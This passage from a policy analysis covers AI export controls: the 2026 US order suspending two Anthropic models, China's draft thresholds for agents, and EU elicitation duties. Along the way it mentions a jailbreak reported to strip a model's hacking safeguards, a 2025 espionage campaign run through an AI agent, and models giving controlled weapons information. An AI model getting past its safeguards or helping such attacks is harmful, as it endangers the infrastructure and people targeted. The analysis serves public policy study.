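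The November limit is also far too high to stop a small group. If each of 2,500 chips processed 1,000 tokens a second for a capable model, together they would process 216 billion tokens a day, though the real speed depends heavily on the model and the chip. That is enough for about 4,300 runs of 50 million tokens, the length at which AISI's agents solved tasks they had failed in shorter runs. A scaffold that needed only 13 percent of the tokens would allow about 33,000 runs a day, compared with the roughly 30 targets of the espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025.

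Splitting the work between providers would weaken the limit further. Training a leading model requires chips that work closely together, so a company gains little from renting a few hundred in each of ten unconnected data centres. Agents can mostly work independently, so a company could run them in all ten and stay below the limit in each. The rule also doesn't cover a criminal gang in a country without an arms embargo, or anyone who runs an open-weight model on chips they already own.

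The limit is more likely to affect a large organisation that wants to run hundreds of thousands of agents, since it would struggle to find that much computing in small, separate pieces. Even then, a licence requirement on data centres can limit only the total amount of work. It doesn't help a provider determine whether the agents on its chips are fixing software or breaking into it.

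## The June 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the online use of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It did so with an is-informed letter, a kind of private notice that officials first devised to warn exporters about suspicious customers. The 2025 control on model weights would not have applied to someone abroad who used an American model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's server. As BIS describes it, the November 2026 rule deals with remote access to chips and servers and doesn't mention access to a model.

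### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Mythos 5, which only a limited group could use, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable's safeguards were meant partly to stop it from helping people hack.

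Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any country, or to any "'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered deemed exports, so a Canadian engineer in one of Anthropic's American offices could not use the models.

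Anthropic said it had no feasible way to block only foreigners at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That night it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", and he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex. The exemption included the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June.

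| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | The public | A limited group |
| From the night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| From 26 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's list |
| After 30 June | No export order in force | No export order in force |

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is normal for a control on users but would be odd for a control on dangerous items. Anthropic said the approved organisations run and defend critical infrastructure. Officials could examine each of those organisations, but not each of the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable.

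### The dispute over the safeguards

Lutnick gave no reason for the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. To the extent that a jailbreak works, it makes Fable equivalent to Mythos. Like a scaffold, a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and takes little effort to use once someone has found it, so the danger came from something a user could add from outside the model.

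Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the government's fullest public explanation in July, in testimony to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

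Officials had some grounds for concern. Mayer Brown points to the models' reported ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them, which would interest any foreign intelligence service. Anthropic itself had withheld Mythos from the general public.

Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow. The US government, AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had revealed a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

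Anthropic believes no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It aims instead to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and to catch misuse through monitoring, for which it stores Fable customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, developers would have to stop releasing leading models.

Only Anthropic has described the demonstration, so outsiders can't judge how narrow the jailbreak was. Anthropic judged Fable by what the known jailbreak had achieved, whereas the government may have been worried about what a better one would achieve. An official who rates a drone by the longest distance it could fly would similarly treat Fable as if it were Mythos. That is cautious, but it means a developer would gain nothing under export controls by improving its safeguards.

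### Is a model "technology"?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR is part of a catch-all clause on military intelligence. It allows BIS to tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries.

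To use section 4817, the department has to treat a model as a technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, whether a product, a program or another technology. For example, the drawings for a missile's fuel pump are technology because they are necessary to produce the pump. Lutnick did not identify what Fable or Mythos is necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition contains the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, when no one could have meant a system like Fable.

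The government could answer that a model's weights are information needed to run it. This is a reasonable argument for controlling weights, as the 2025 rule did, but Anthropic's customers never received the weights. Officials might instead argue that the model contains technology for intrusion software, which is already on the control list. But a general-purpose model would then count as technology for everything it can explain, from pumps to vaccines, and nearly every entry on the list would apply to it.

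Whether a model is only software matters most for foreigners inside the United States. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, but not the use of a finished program. If a model is only software, BIS had little basis for stopping Anthropic's foreign staff from using it.

Section 4817 also requires consultation between agencies and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, lists the questions that two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent the department on 18 June, including whether it had taken those steps. Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters don't follow the same process as licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. That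 may be a sufficient answer for a letter under section 744.22(b), but it doesn't explain how the department could use section 4817 without following that section's procedure.

### Is online use an export?

BIS had considered similar questions three times before. BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the EAR, because the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider also didn't have to ask about customers' nationality.

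In a January 2011 opinion, BIS decided that a cloud provider does not export its customers' data, so letting its foreign IT administrators see that data is not a deemed export (summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013).

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses the closest case to a hosted model. A company wanted to let foreign customers use programs on its American servers without downloading them. Some of the programs were encryption products that certain foreign governments could not receive without a licence. BIS concluded that those governments could use the products online without a licence because there was "no export of software".

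All three opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and companies had based their plans on them for years. If Fable is software, the 2014 opinion seems to allow a foreigner to use it online.

The government may have a way around these opinions. They address a limited range of situations, as Nixon Peabody (2011) noted of the first two, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The provider in that case could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model, and its servers process each request and generate the answer. BIS also accepted in 2014 that using a program online might export technology, even though it does not export the program itself. These distinctions are plausible, but officials had never used them to control a model and had not warned companies that they would.

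Members of Congress evidently thought the law had a gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under current law, physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows. If he was right, the June order went beyond the department's powers.

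His statement is useful evidence, but one chamber's view in 2026 can't determine the meaning of a 2018 Act. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the announcement of a similar Senate bill by Senator McCormick's office, is worded more carefully and says only that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address remote access.

The two bills would also affect AI models differently. The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers access by any foreign person, over any network, to any item under American export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the item's use could pose a serious risk. That would support an order like the one in June if a model counts as an item.

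According to a summary by Congress Docket, the Senate bill covers only governments, companies and people from China and certain other countries. It also covers only infrastructure services, in which customers rent computers and run their own software on them. A customer who sends questions to Fable is using Anthropic's software, so the Senate bill could become law without giving BIS the power it claimed in June. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's definition of infrastructure is too narrow even for the bill's main purpose, which is to control rented chips.

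Neither bill had become law by August 2026, when PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill as before the Senate Banking Committee.

### A clause about some countries, applied to all

Even if using a model online counts as an export, section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, including China and Russia, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner, including a schoolteacher in Norway. Mayer Brown found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on this clause. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that is-informed letters usually restrict exports to specific customers. The Commerce Department has sent many of these letters to companies that sell chipmaking equipment to China.

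The best argument for the wider order is that online customers can lie about where they are. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude even though Anthropic didn't sell to China. If a Chinese agency can open an account that appears to be Norwegian, a ban on Chinese accounts won't keep it out.

But the same agency can also open an account that appears to be American, and the order left Americans free to use both models. The argument is also too broad, because almost any online service could be diverted this way, and the clause's list of countries would then restrict nothing. BIS would have a stronger case if it had evidence of particular accounts or resellers, which it could name in a letter.

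Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Among other claims, Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. No judge ruled on the government's reading of either provision, so BIS could try the same approach again.

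### What a catch-all can do to a model

The order took effect within hours, three days after Fable's release, whereas the 2025 control on weights never took effect in practice. Lutnick only had to name two products, without a training threshold, a test score or a choice of scaffold. Naming products is an advantage when the danger comes from something that appears after release, such as a new jailbreak or a better scaffold, because a list entry can't be written in advance to cover either.

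The speed depended on Anthropic running the models on its own servers. If it had published Fable's weights on 9 June, a letter on 12 June would have come too late.

Secrecy was the main problem for everyone else. The government did not publish the letter, so other developers could not find out which ability had prompted the order or how to avoid a similar one. The four House members asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

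Anthropic was also the only company known to have received such an order. Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was targeting it. There is no direct evidence of this. The department could have addressed the suspicion by publishing its reasons and showing how rival models performed, but it did neither.

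A letter to one company can still influence the rest. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter was not the only reason for caution, because an executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary system in which developers can show officials a model up to 30 days before release. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Given that answer, developers may reasonably wonder how voluntary the system is.

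Mayer Brown suggests a more open method, in which BIS identifies the technical features that worry it and publishes them in a temporary category of the control list. All developers would then face the same rule. This method would take longer, and officials would again have to choose a scaffold and a computing budget for any test of what a model can do.

The order also required Anthropic to know the nationality of everyone who used its models. In 2009, BIS had told cloud providers that they did not need to ask users for this information. Checking passports when people sign up would help, but it wouldn't show who used the account later. Greenberg Traurig points out that internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a model raise the same difficulty. Suppose a company in Ohio runs an agent that uses Fable 5 to answer its employees' questions. Anthropic's servers receive every request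 from one American customer, although the employee asking may be in Mexico. If the agent is working by itself, no one is typing, and the law has no rule for whose nationality counts.

In practice, the rule against foreigners also cut off Americans, including security teams that, according to Anthropic, use abilities like the one in the demonstration every day to protect their systems.

### Controlling what the model produces

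When someone abroad uses a hosted model, only the answer crosses the border. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law already applies to some of these answers. The State Department controls a detailed design for a missile guidance system because of the information in it, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model produced the design.

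Researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested this with an expert on the munitions list. They asked public models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably need an arms licence, in at least one of the categories they tried. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the test doesn't show how much that information would help a weapons programme.

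Much of what a model produces is already public and therefore exempt. The article argues that this exemption has limits because a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and because a reply to one person is not a publication. It also argues that the developer is the exporter when it runs the model itself. Civil penalties don't depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

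However, a 2009 BIS opinion suggests that an AI developer might not be liable. It held that a provider of computing power does not export the data that customers produce with it. A court could reasonably treat AI developers differently, because those customers brought their own data, while an AI developer supplies most of the knowledge in the answer.

Applying the rules to each answer would be very hard. An expert may need hours to classify a set of technical details, and the result depends on who receives them. A company might be free to send a document to a Canadian in Canada, need a licence to show it to a South African in the United States, and be unable to send it to a Russian in Russia. A model would have to decide in seconds, relying on what users say about themselves. If it refused every doubtful question, it would be useless to many honest engineers, who could turn to Chinese models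 instead. The article therefore recommends strict rules only for the most sensitive subjects, with some allowance for mistakes.

Outputs are harder to classify than weights, because a developer releases weights once but its model answers questions continuously. But outputs are easier to stop, and Anthropic ended all of Fable's in one evening. A single bad answer also reveals far less than a copy of the model does.

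Rules on information also fit a chatbot better than an agent. An agent that breaks into a network mostly produces commands, many of which network administrators also use at work. The foreign customer might receive only the stolen files and no controlled technology. BIS has said that the EAR do not control hacking as a service, so a rule on outputs could miss the whole attack.

The rule on U.S. persons avoids this problem because it covers services as well as exports. BIS confirmed in its 2009 opinion that a cloud provider breaks the rule if it knowingly gives direct help to certain missile projects, or to anyone's chemical or biological weapons, even though the service is outside the EAR. BIS's 2022 power over support for foreign intelligence services could extend this approach to state hacking. BIS would not have to show that a model is technology or that using it online is an export, but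 it would still have to tell the developer which customers to refuse, or show that the developer already knew.

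## China's October 2026 draft controls on agents

The letter to Anthropic named two products and gave no technical reason for choosing them. By contrast, the control China proposed four months later has published thresholds that apply to every company. Some of these thresholds describe agents separately from the models inside them, which none of the American measures of 2025 and 2026 had done.

### The catalogue and the duty to register

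The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October, which proposes additions to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part and need a licence to export those in the restricted part.

CSET counts the catalogue among the three main documents that list China's controlled exports. The other two cover dual-use items, and Beijing has used the dual-use system to retaliate in trade disputes, for example by restricting critical minerals. The research firm Trivium says on Sinica Podcast that the catalogue is far less well known and has regulated industrial technology since 2001. The government added battery manufacturing in July 2025, which CSET took as evidence that China was confident it led the world in that field. The agent entries therefore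 belong to a system that mostly protects industrial advantages, which may be why they focus on how well an agent performs and include little about the harm it could do.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export controls, 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. Two of the AI entries concern hacking. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence to export technology for finding software flaws with AI. The malicious-code ban resembles Wassenaar's entry for programs that build spyware, except that a Wassenaar member can still license a sale.

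One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue is in force, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before it exports any technology on the draft list. The duty applies in four cases:

1. The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. It licenses someone abroad to use technology held in China.
3. The owner of the technology, or whoever controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
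4. The ministry tells the company to register, which works much like an American is-informed letter.

To register, the company reports who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. Registration is not a licence, and companies decide for themselves whether their technology matches an entry. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics points out in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that the duty also covers exports already under way. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered within a week. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

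The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. *Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) found no amended draft on the ministry's pages on 28 October. The thresholds below come from the October text, and the final catalogue may set different ones.

### The thresholds for agents

The details are in an annex to the announcement. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese current-affairs magazine, reports the figures for agents in full. An agent technology would need a licence if it passed any one of these three tests:

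| Test | Scale | Accuracy or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a job into a chain of at least 20 sub-tasks | At least 80% accuracy in breaking up the job; at least 90% of sub-tasks succeed |
| Working together | At least 60 agents at the same time | Takes no more than twice as long as a single agent; at least 85% consistency |
| Using tools | At least 200 third-party tools | Picks the right tool at least 90% of the time; at least 90% success when three or more tools work together |

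An agent that usually fails at long jobs could still meet the planning test and need a licence. If it completes each sub-task 90 percent of the time and gets no second attempts, its chance of completing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

A second set of conditions applies only when an agent meets all of them together:

- It plans at least 20 steps deep, or runs at least 10 agents at once.
- It makes complex decisions in a changing situation within 200 milliseconds, while controlling at least 10 units.
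- It beats more than 90 percent of people on a standard benchmark for strategic games.

Most agents built on language models would probably not meet the time limit, because the model takes longer than that to write a command. Rong thinks these conditions are aimed at technology with both military and civilian uses, and suggests they may also cover the programs that Tencent and NetEase built to play strategy games. If so, the companies could still sell the games abroad, but would need a licence to transfer the decision-making software behind them.

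The outright ban covers agents that reach the same thresholds and serve "specially or mainly" critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, 2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster, explains in the commentary *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that the same technology falls in the restricted or the prohibited part depending on where it is used and for whom. A company that sells a planning agent to offices could apply for a licence to export it. If the company adapted the agent mainly for the army, it could not export that version.

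English-language reports translate the condition differently. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the ban covers agents "designed to be used" in such settings, while Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) refers to agents that "serve" them. The difference would matter to a company whose general-purpose agent had become popular with ministries. Its early business plans might help it under a test of design, as they could under the American "specially designed" test, but they would not help under a test of use.

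This ban does not cover an agent that meets none of the thresholds, even if its developer built it for the army, although other Chinese rules on military exports might still apply.

### The thresholds for models

The draft controls models under a separate entry. A model needs an export licence if its training took at least 10^26 operations (the figure in the 2025 American control), if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (its weights), or if it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export. The draft also restricts models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and bans the export of those trained on "core data", whatever their size.

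Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and unpublished weights, so Rong expects it to need a licence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. However, the controls don't cover it because its weights are already public.

The top-ten test measures how a model ranks against its rivals, so a model can drop out of the top ten within months because others overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

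### One scaffold with two models

Suppose a company in Beijing writes a scaffold for office work. The scaffold has the model split each request into sub-tasks and lets it choose from 250 tools made by other companies. To find out whether it needs a licence, the company tests the scaffold on the same jobs with a weak model and then a strong one. The scores below are invented.

| Measure | Threshold | With the weak model | With the strong model |
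|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-tasks in the chain | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Accuracy in breaking up the job | 80% | 64% | 88% |
| Sub-tasks that succeed | 90% | 75% | 94% |
| Third-party tools | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| Right tool chosen | 90% | 81% | 95% |
| Success with three or more tools | 90% | 70% | 92% |
| Licence needed? | | No | Yes |

The company's code is the same in both columns. The scaffold determines the number of tools, but most of the other results depend on both the scaffold and the model. The scaffold fails both the planning test and the tool test with the weak model, and passes both with the strong one. Passing either test would have been enough to require a licence.

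Better code can also move a pair across a threshold. Suppose the company adds a few lines that check each sub-task and repeat it once if it fails. If the check never makes a mistake and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the success rate with the weak model becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.75)² = 0.94

That is above the 90 percent threshold. The pair would still fail the planning test because the model breaks jobs into sub-tasks badly, but better instructions might improve that too. It is unclear from the reported thresholds whether officials would count a sub-task that succeeded only on the second attempt.

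The draft controls also don't say which model to test with when a company exports a scaffold by itself. If the company may test with whatever model it ships, it can ship a weak one that the buyer then replaces, usually by changing a setting. Testing with the strongest model available would close this loophole, and it is how the MTCR would treat a drone. But most well-made scaffolds with enough tools might then need a licence, and a scaffold that didn't need one in October could need one in December because somebody had released a better model. If the ministry chose a standard test model, results would be repeatable, but they would lose their meaning as newer models came out.

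Yuyuan Tantian argues that clear numbers spare companies from guessing what regulators want. This is true of parameters, which anyone with the weights can count, and of training operations, which the developer budgets for, but much less true of an accuracy score for a model paired with a scaffold. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations on the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mainly want clearer operating guidance.

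Another problem with the 60-agent test is that its result depends on hardware. If one agent needs an hour, 60 working together must finish within two hours. Software that might easily meet that limit at a company with plenty of chips could miss it on a tenth as many and be exempt.

### What the exclusions leave under control

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to publish restricted technology for the first time would need a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically, almost as soon as the company applied.

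The exclusion for online use does not clearly cover agents. The ministry told reporters, in answers that Xinhua reprinted as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (新华网, 2026), that foreign customers may use a restricted large model through an API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests), an app or a website, and that this is not an export of large-model technology. It didn't say the same of agents. Its general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so an agent that runs entirely on servers in China should be outside the controls too. But many agents, like Codex, run partly on the customer's computer, so supplying one to a foreign customer sends some of the scaffold abroad. The ministry also said that products made with listed technology are not controlled, which may cover an ordinary app, though perhaps not a copy of its source code.

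Applied to an agent that reaches a threshold, and leaving aside those under the outright ban, the rules appear to work like this:

| What the Chinese company does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells the source code to a foreign buyer | Needs a licence |
| Installs the agent on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
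| Publishes the code for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Exports code that is already public | No control |
| Lets foreign customers use it online | Probably no control |

The June order on Fable and Mythos stopped foreigners from using the two models online, while American rules left published weights uncontrolled. China's draft does almost the reverse, controlling the handover of code and know-how but not online use. It therefore would not stop someone planning an attack like the 2025 espionage campaign from renting a Chinese agent, although the provider could still close the account.

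The remaining controls apply mostly to private code. Rong thinks Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu might need licences to transfer their agent frameworks abroad or install them for foreign customers. If a company built its product on a public scaffold such as OpenClaw, the controls could cover only the company's own additions.

A foreign buyer who was refused a licence could easily download the open-source version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has more than 2 trillion parameters and is exempt. The buyer could then add a public scaffold and connect 200 tools, still without a licence, and the resulting agent might pass the tool test. It would lack the private refinement in a commercial framework. Experiments with recent models suggest that this refinement often saves tokens but adds only a little ability on software work, so the draft might make a foreign agent more expensive to run without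 making it much less capable.

### Safety, or keeping technology at home?

The ministry gives security as its main reason for the AI entries. It warns that hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and says controls should keep humans in charge of AI. It also describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The thresholds do apply to every destination, unlike the American controls on chips, although the ministry promises easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

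Security is a convincing reason for the two hacking entries, but a much weaker one for the agent entries. A framework that coordinates 60 agents could run an attack or a call centre, and the draft would give its developer an automatic licence to publish it to everyone, including attackers. The Biden administration's control on model weights was just as lenient towards publication.

Outside commentary on the draft mostly emphasises keeping technology in China. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), calls the draft the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to competition with Washington. The state newspaper Global Times cites Chinese analysts who say such updates are needed to stop core technologies from leaving China. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told the Associated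 Press that the draft could be a response to Western countries' own "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies.

A wish to keep technology at home doesn't fully explain the terms either, because open-source release sends technology abroad for good. The terms make more sense if Beijing wants Chinese companies to win foreign users without coming under foreign ownership. Under the draft, a company can sell access to its agent or publish the code to attract developers, and officials look closely only when it sells the technology itself. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* supports this reading. It summarises a report that regulators had asked leading companies how to prevent advanced technologies and "star start-ups from being acquired by the west". Reuters had reported in July that officials were also discussing limits on foreign access to the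 most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft did not limit online access in this way.

### Meta's blocked purchase of Manus

Regulators already had one such start-up in mind, the Chinese company Butterfly Effect, whose agent Manus attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. Manus ran on models that other companies had trained, so its maker's main assets were the scaffold and the skill of the people who built it. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company and build Manus into its own products. Rong puts the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

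Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that the deal was over and that it was independent again. According to Rong, the original plan was to develop technology in China, set up a shell company in Singapore and sell the package to a large American company. The briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* took the decision as a signal that Beijing now treats agents as a strategically sensitive industry.

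The office looked at who would own the company, so it did not need to measure the agent's planning or count its tools. Reviewing ownership avoids the problem of rating a scaffold without its model, and it protects things that a rule on code would miss. Free scaffolds were easy to find, so Meta was presumably paying $2 billion for the team, the customers and many small improvements that nobody outside the company had seen, rather than for a loop that calls tools.

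However, blocking the sale did not make agents safer. Meta could still write its own scaffold or adapt a public one, and people abroad could still use Manus. The decision also came four months after the announcement. If Meta's engineers had studied the code by then, they would have kept what they learned after Meta returned the company.

The new duty to register would give officials earlier warning, because it applies before a foreign owner takes control of a listed technology. But it covers technology held in China, so a founder who first moves to Singapore and has a new team write the next version there could argue that there is nothing Chinese to register. American controls similarly did not apply to the encryption software that Eric Young wrote in Australia.

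## The EU AI Act and California's bills: duties on the model's developer

Export controls apply when something crosses a border or changes owner. The European Union's AI Act instead puts duties on the company that develops a model, wherever it is based, once it offers the model in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models must also find out what their models could do after others add tools and scaffolds. California's legislature passed a bill imposing a similar duty in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

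### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build with them. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. A system is closer to the finished product, and usually has an interface. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the law has no category for agents, but an agent is typically a system that contains a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules apply. (The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office enforces the rules on models.)

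The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training computation as a rough test of generality. A model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it does just one thing.

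Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the 2025 American control and in China's draft. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

Point (e) of that annex covers a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools, and the European Commission says either can decide whether the model is designated. The Commission had already accepted in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

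The American export control had no provision for the fivefold gap, but the Commission could designate a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations if a scaffold made it perform like one at the threshold. Officials have to notice the model first, however, and the extra duties begin only when the developer learns of the decision, which may be too late for an open-weight model.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones, but not that its safeguards make the model harmless. The Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as a reason to drop a model from the group. By that reasoning, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would be in the same group.

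The strictest duties also cover open-weight models, which the American and Chinese export rules mostly do not restrict. Developers of open-source models are excused from some of the paperwork, but only if the model poses no systemic risk.

### Testing with other people's scaffolds

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 sets out one way to do this, and companies that don't sign it must show that they comply in another way. The part on advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models, not systems. Its signatories still agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the "other software into which the model may be integrated" and the computing power it will have when it runs.

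An appendix covers elicitation, the work of finding out the most that a model can do. Testers should adjust scaffolds, tools, prompts and computing budgets, and fine-tune the model where that helps. They have to meet at least two standards:

1. They match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
2. They match the expected use of the model, with equivalent scaffolds or tools. This covers products that the developer is planning or considering. It also covers products already built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out the same use of its own model.

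Suppose a developer is studying the risk that a criminal gang will use its new model to attack hospitals. Under the first standard, its testers should build what the gang could build, perhaps a free scaffold connected to open-source security programs. Under the second, they should give the model a command tool if rival models already run in programming agents that have one. Anthropic has described the framework behind the 2025 espionage campaign, so a developer cannot easily claim that combining a model with such tools was unforeseeable.

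The Code suggests at least 20 business days for testing most risks, about twice as long as AISI's staff spent improving their hacking scaffold. It also requires "adequate" computing budgets for long runs but gives no figure, even though AISI's experience with token limits shows that the size of the budget matters a lot.

Signatories to the Code must add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Davidson and colleagues suggested a similar buffer, but neither they nor the Code specifies its size. Developers must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when fully elicited, much as missile-control officials rate a drone by its best trade-off between fuel and payload.

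Testing continues after release. A developer has to update its report to the AI Office if new tools, more computing power or new uses in other products undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish a new assessment before doing so. The Code also suggests watching software repositories and public forums to see what people are doing with the model. If a dangerous scaffold appears, the developer can restrict access, provided it hosts the model itself.

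Some evidence of how developers test is public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight American and Chinese developers with the appendix. The techniques it records include flexible token limits in hacking tests.

### When someone else changes the model

The original developer isn't responsible for every later version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the modified version if it changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. The guidelines give a rough test:

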